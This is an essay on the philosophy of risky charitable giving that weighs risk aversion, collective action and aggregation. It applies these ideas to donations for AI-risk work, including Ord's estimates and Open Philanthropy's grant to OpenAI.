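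Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that in simple cases a donor should give everything to one charity, because we should maximize expected welfare when we choose for other people, even if we may be cautious about our own. Snowden accepts that there can be good reasons to split donations in more realistic cases, but the best of them apply to large grant-makers. For example, a charity may do less good with its tenth million dollars than with its first, but this rarely matters to someone giving $1,000.

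In a July talk, Buchak (2026) argued that choosing a gamble on someone else's behalf is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. If so, Snowden's rule is more controversial than it looks, since many people would not distribute benefits just to maximize the total.

Some of the appeal of certainty may come from selfishness. *I Choose For You* (2026), an experimental study of choices made for others, recounts an earlier experiment by Exley, who found that people use risk as an excuse to be selfish. Participants were less willing to donate when the charity's payoff was riskier. This is a reason to distrust people who keep their money because aid is uncertain, but it is a weak objection to Pummer, whose donor gives the same amount whether the benefit is certain or risky.

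### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Greaves and colleagues think many donors who appeal to risk aversion are really averse to risk about how much difference they themselves make. Their main example is Evie, who can spend $1,000 on reducing the risk of human extinction or on global health. She believes that reducing extinction risk has far more expected value, but that her money has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction. She could excuse choosing global health by treating tiny probabilities as zero, but only if she applied that rule to her own chance of preventing extinction, because the chance of extinction itself may be quite large.

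According to Greaves and colleagues, this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to go better. In one of their examples, the world's value depends on a fair coin toss. If a donor does nothing, it will be 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and, say, 22 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 22. B is better for the world, since both options give an even chance of 10 and B's other outcome is 22 rather than 20. But a donor who wants to be sure of making a difference may choose A.

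The conflict is worse when several people give. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both choose them, exactly one will succeed. If both dislike risk in their own results, they choose the safe projects and together save four people but do some harm. They would have been certain to save four people without the harm if both had chosen the risky projects.

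In a larger version of this case, based on Pummer's numbers, each of 300 donors can either take a 99% chance of saving one person or hold one of 300 tickets in a lottery where the winning ticket saves 600 people. If everyone takes a ticket, 600 people are certain to be saved, but if everyone takes the safer option, only about 297 are. Yet Pummer says the safer option is permissible in almost exactly the choice each donor faces.

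The stronger claim, that you must take the safer rescue, seems to face its most serious problem when donors agree that everyone will take a ticket. It implies that every donor who keeps the agreement acts wrongly, unless Pummer counts the tickets as one set of gambles. The weaker claim, that you may take the safer rescue, still leaves you free to make this agreement with the other donors.

Greaves and colleagues suggest that people want to make a difference themselves because it would make their lives more meaningful. They do not conclude that this desire is wrong, but they object that a life of real benevolence seems more meaningful than a "semi-egoistic halfway house". A non-consequentialist could accept this objection and still count the wish for a meaningful life as a permitting reason. But it is hard to see how a donor's wish for meaning could make it wrong to take the gamble that saves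 more strangers on average.

### One donor's gambles or everyone's

Pummer's reversal depends on having many gambles, which can be counted in several ways. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao treats each choice as part of a long series of decisions. Zhao argues that, over a large enough series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that we always choose the option with the highest expected value. If that preference should guide each choice, even a single gamble with higher expected value is worth taking. This would also avoid the odd result that someone who receives 1,500 offers on the same day should accept them all, but may refuse each one if they arrive a week apart.

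A single donor may make only a short series of grants, however. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, estimates that someone who makes five grants, each with a 4% chance of a big success, has an 82% chance of getting none. By the same arithmetic, a donor would need to make 113 grants to have a 99% chance of at least one success. Some large funds make well over a hundred grants a year. Lewars, who runs a risk-tolerant fund for global health, suggests that donors put 20% to 30% of their giving into such funds and most of the rest into charities backed by strong evidence.

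A commenter asked why donors should not give everything to the option with the highest expected value. Lewars replied that this could be defensible, but did not want to recommend it without knowing the donor. Pooling donations makes it likely that the fund will succeed at something, but not that any particular $1,000 will change the result.

If each donor counts only their own gambles, what donors should do depends on who holds the money. One rich donor with 1,500 gambles should take them, while 1,500 poorer donors with one gamble each may all refuse, though the same lives are at stake. Greaves and colleagues note that a group can avoid Rio and Renzo's mistake if its members care about the difference they make together. But they doubt there is a good reason to limit the group to Rio and Renzo, and including everyone probably leads back to caring about how the world goes.

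Counting everyone's gambles would help Pummer explain why a $500 donor should buy nets, but it would make it hard to justify refusing a gamble like Risky Diffusion, since somebody is nearly always funding other long shots. A non-consequentialist could answer that we are each responsible for our own gifts and cannot assume that others will do their part. That may preserve the permission to refuse, but then the small donor to AMF can use the same answer.

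Even if everyone's gambles count, together they do not always make it nearly certain that someone will benefit. If 1,500 gambles each have a 1/300 chance of success and involve separate groups of people, they will almost surely save someone. But if a million donors each have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the same catastrophe, their combined chance is at most one in a thousand, so probably none of them will make a difference.

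## What this means for funding work on AI risk

Pummer does not mention AI in *Risky Giving*, but he does in two later works. In *The Rules of Rescue*, he lists charities that work on existential risks, including risks from AI, among the ways of helping that have a low enough risk of doing harm. He also doubts that any single charity is best across all causes, so his list is not advice to choose AI work over malaria nets.

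In his 2020 review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pummer reports Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Ord puts the total risk at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, compared with about one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. The danger from AI is a system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect and has goals at odds with our flourishing. Pummer calls the AI estimate alarming, but he warns that there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events. He says a more sceptical method might put the total risk at one in 1,000.

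### Is preventing extinction always good?

Ord argues that very different moral views agree on the importance of reducing existential risk. Pummer replies that some major views are exceptions, and that these exceptions affect which risks matter most.

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that causing harm is worse than letting it happen. Pummer imagines an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth unless we deflect it. If we deflect it, many future people will have good lives, but many others will have lives not worth living. We would be causally responsible for those bad lives in a way that we would not be for the impact. A believer in the doctrine may say that deflecting the asteroid is wrong, or that it is permissible but less important than it looks. This challenges MacAskill and Mogensen's view that work to prevent extinction escapes their paralysis argument.

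Another is the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people whose lives are not worth living but not good to create people whose lives are. On this view, the good lives of future generations cannot make up for the bad ones. Some defenders conclude that preventing extinction is very bad as far as future people are concerned, and they could argue that this outweighs even the deaths of everyone now alive.

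Pummer endorses neither view, but he finds Ord's replies to the asymmetry incomplete. Ord suggests that our descendants might relieve the suffering of alien life. Pummer says this reply relies on a small chance of an enormous benefit. Ord also suggests that humanity should survive for now because the asymmetry may be false, and if people later become sure it is true, they could still choose a peaceful extinction. Pummer answers that they may no longer have that choice, because humanity could become locked into a terrible future.

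Almost everyone, including defenders of the asymmetry, has reason to prevent a permanent dystopia, and Pummer thinks dystopia seems to make up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other existential risks. AI work can therefore appeal to donors who give little weight to extinction, but only if it also makes dystopia less likely. Some of it may not, since a method that makes AI systems obey their owners could prevent an AI takeover and still help a dictator stay in power.

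### The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of preventing one

People who call AI risk a low-probability cause may mean that a catastrophe is unlikely, or that a donation is unlikely to prevent one. Ord's one in ten is the chance of a catastrophe, whereas the one in a billion in Pummer's review is the chance of preventing one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates, from a survey of AI experts in May and June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk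 this century to AI.

The 10% and Ord's one in ten are estimates of different outcomes, so the first does not confirm the second. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed a tenth of its members, and a permanent dystopia might kill nobody. But both figures are too high for the risk to be called remote.

The chance that one person's gift makes the difference is far smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that $1 billion of spending lowers the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9%. There is a 90% chance that humanity would have survived anyway, a 9% chance that it dies out despite the spending, and a 1% chance that the spending saves it. A $3,000 gift is three millionths of the total. If its effect is proportional, it has about a 1-in-33-million chance of preventing extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the gift saves 240 lives in expectation, not counting future generations.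 The table compares this with nets, using GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life saved.

| A $3,000 gift | Malaria nets | AI work (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 0.55 | 240 |
| Chance of saving anyone | about 42% | 1 in 33 million |
| Gain in each protected person's chance of survival | roughly 1 in 300 | 1 in 33 million |

Even if the invented rate is far too high, AI work would still save more lives in expectation than nets. Spending $1 billion on nets would save about 182,000 people, and spending it on AI work would save as many in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 44,000. If the total risk is the sceptical one in 1,000, AI accounts for all of it, and $1 billion removes a tenth of it, as before, then the $3,000 gift saves 2.4 expected lives, over four times as many as it would if spent on nets.

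But the spending may remove much less than a tenth of the risk, or none. Giving What We Can recommends work on global catastrophic risks but warns that the evidence is weaker than for its other high-priority causes. Nobody can confirm that a project has failed to prevent an existential catastrophe until the catastrophe happens. The calculation therefore depends most on the estimate of how much risk the spending removes, which is also the hardest number to check.

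The gift resembles Risky Diffusion, in which a donor saves a whole group or nobody, but its odds of success are about 110,000 times longer. Pummer's view that a donor may decline such a gamble seems to apply here too, though not automatically. In that example, the gamble saves about twice as many people on average as the safer rescue, and here it saves 440 times as many. The alternative here is also less safe, since $3,000 worth of nets will more likely than not save no one.

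Pummer's case for taking many gambles doesn't apply either, since even the 333,000 or so gifts that make up the full $1 billion together have a 99% chance of making no difference. Donors who also fund work on pandemics and nuclear war are only a little more likely to make a difference. Their combined chance of preventing a catastrophe can't exceed the chance that one would otherwise happen, which is one in six even on Ord's figures.

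### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

At the end of *Risky Giving*, Pummer suggests that readers who still find overseas charities too risky could save their money and give later, or fund research into the benefits and harms of charities that help people in extreme poverty. He gives GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project as an example and says that this kind of giving carries "virtually no risk of harming others".

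The project did much more than study charities. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion, but doesn't say how much of that went to AI. It started funding AI safety in 2015, before Pummer's article came out.

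In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. This was eight times its three-year grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to reduce AI risk (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017). Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member.

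Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It said it was willing to invest a lot for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were its technical advisors and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

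People who worry about AI risk still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI sped up dangerous development. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant who had gone over the history with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The participant thought it more likely that OpenAI would have had to raise money and create its for-profit company sooner. Another participant asked whether, without the grant, OpenAI would have run out of money before it could persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt called the grant "quite likely the best grant" Open Philanthropy had made, judged by the good that would not have happened without it.

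If other donors would have replaced the money, the grant's defenders have a reasonable point, because the $30 million did little to speed OpenAI up and the board seat still gave Open Philanthropy influence it would not have had. But a small amount of acceleration could cancel a large benefit. At the invented rate above, $30 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. The surveyed experts put the risk eight points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and many explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. If speed accounts for the whole difference and the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, a grant that makes rapid progress 0.4 points more likely does as much harm as good.

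None of this refutes Pummer's remark, which was about charity research and came before the grant, or his later view of AI charities, many of which don't build AI systems. But OpenAI was a non-profit with a mission to build safe AI, so a donor who wants a low risk of doing harm has to look at what an organisation will do with the money.

### Who bears the risk

Human extinction would kill everyone, so a project that changes its probability changes the risk to everyone alive. If a safety project might cause an accident but lowers the overall chance of extinction, each person is in the position of the ill people who receive drug X, because they stand to gain more than they risk. Pummer does not make this argument, but under his test the balancing looks intrapersonal, more clearly than with nets, where some traders and fishers may gain very little.

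Other AI harms are less evenly spread. The median expert in the institute's survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, which would harm some people but not others. Safety work can also leave some people worse off. If it delays useful AI systems, a patient with a disease those systems might have helped cure loses a chance of treatment, and may not live long enough to benefit much from a safer world.

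The intrapersonal justification also works only if the project lowers the overall risk. Pummer gives exact odds for drug X, but well-informed people disagree about whether the OpenAI grant made the world safer. If the grant raised the risk, it made everyone's prospects worse, and affecting everyone does not excuse that. Donors who accept Pummer's test therefore have a reason to prefer safety projects that are unlikely to speed up AI development, even if a grant to a leading laboratory might have a larger effect.

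### Do tiny benefits to billions of people add up?

The figure of 240 expected lives saved comes from adding up a 1-in-33-million chance of being saved for each of 8 billion people. Many non-consequentialists object to this kind of addition. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) examines what their objection implies for longtermism, the view that in some of our most important decisions the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future.

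In Curran's example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. The research would halve the risk of a fatal catastrophe in a country of 100 million people, from one in a million to one in two million, which saves 50 people in expectation. But each patient stands to gain almost a whole life, while the research improves each citizen's chance of survival by only one in two million. If Arthur has to compare people's claims one at a time, he must treat the patients.

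Some non-consequentialists allow smaller claims to add up if they are large enough to be relevant. Curran tests relevance by asking whether someone could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller burden when bearing it would spare another person the larger one. For example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and if he crosses, there is a tiny risk that a car will kill him. It would be wrong for him to stay where he is, so his claim to avoid the tiny risk is not relevant to the child's claim.

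Arthur can't justify the research by the number of people it will probably save. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone in the country or nobody, so he is almost certain that the research will save no one. If each citizen's risk were independent, the justification would work, because he could expect the research to save about 50 people. Curran concludes that Arthur still has to treat the patients. This gives defenders of Pummer's stronger claim about Risky Diffusion, that you must take the safer rescue, a better argument.

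*If Contractualism, Then AMF* reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to others. Contractualism generally favours helping very poor people alive today over protecting future people, even when helping them has lower expected value. This may be because a net improves a child's chance of survival about 110,000 times as much as the $3,000 gift to AI work improves any one person's (last row of the table).

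Yet the result changes if donors act together. At the invented rate, $1 billion raises everyone's chance of survival by 1 in 100. Harry could plausibly refuse a 1-in-100 risk of death, so by Curran's own test the claims of all 8 billion people may be relevant. It would be strange if a government could justify spending the $1 billion while each of the 333,000 donors who might raise the same sum had to refuse to contribute.

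Curran does not treat the argument as a clear win against longtermism, because it would also count against many efforts to reduce the risk of natural disasters. Curran thinks a plausible moral theory should at least permit those efforts.

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues that rejecting longtermism whatever the facts leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. In one outcome, people today have great lives and a much larger number of future people have okay lives. In another, the future people have the great lives. The second outcome can have more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality. Someone who denies that it is better has to accept that an outcome can be better in all three respects without being better overall. Appealing to uncertainty does not easily avoid the problem, because a series of small trades, like those in Beckstead and Thomas's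 paradox, leads from a certain benefit to a small chance of a much larger one.

Wilkinson and Curran can both be right. Wilkinson's claim is about which prospects are better, not what anyone must do, and Curran accepts that long-term projects usually do more good in expectation.

Wilkinson also allows that someone could reject longtermism on empirical grounds. David Thorstad does this in *High risk, low reward*, arguing that the higher the risk humanity faces, the less valuable it is to reduce that risk. For example, suppose every century brings a one-in-six chance of extinction. Humanity would then survive about five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to six, which is a large benefit but not an astronomical one.

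Ord could reply that the danger is temporary. If the risk falls after this century to one in 2,000 per century, his upper limit for natural risks, removing this century's risk adds about 333 expected centuries. The value of AI work to future generations therefore depends heavily on whether later centuries will be much safer than this one. The 240 expected lives in the example don't depend on this, because they are the lives of people already alive.
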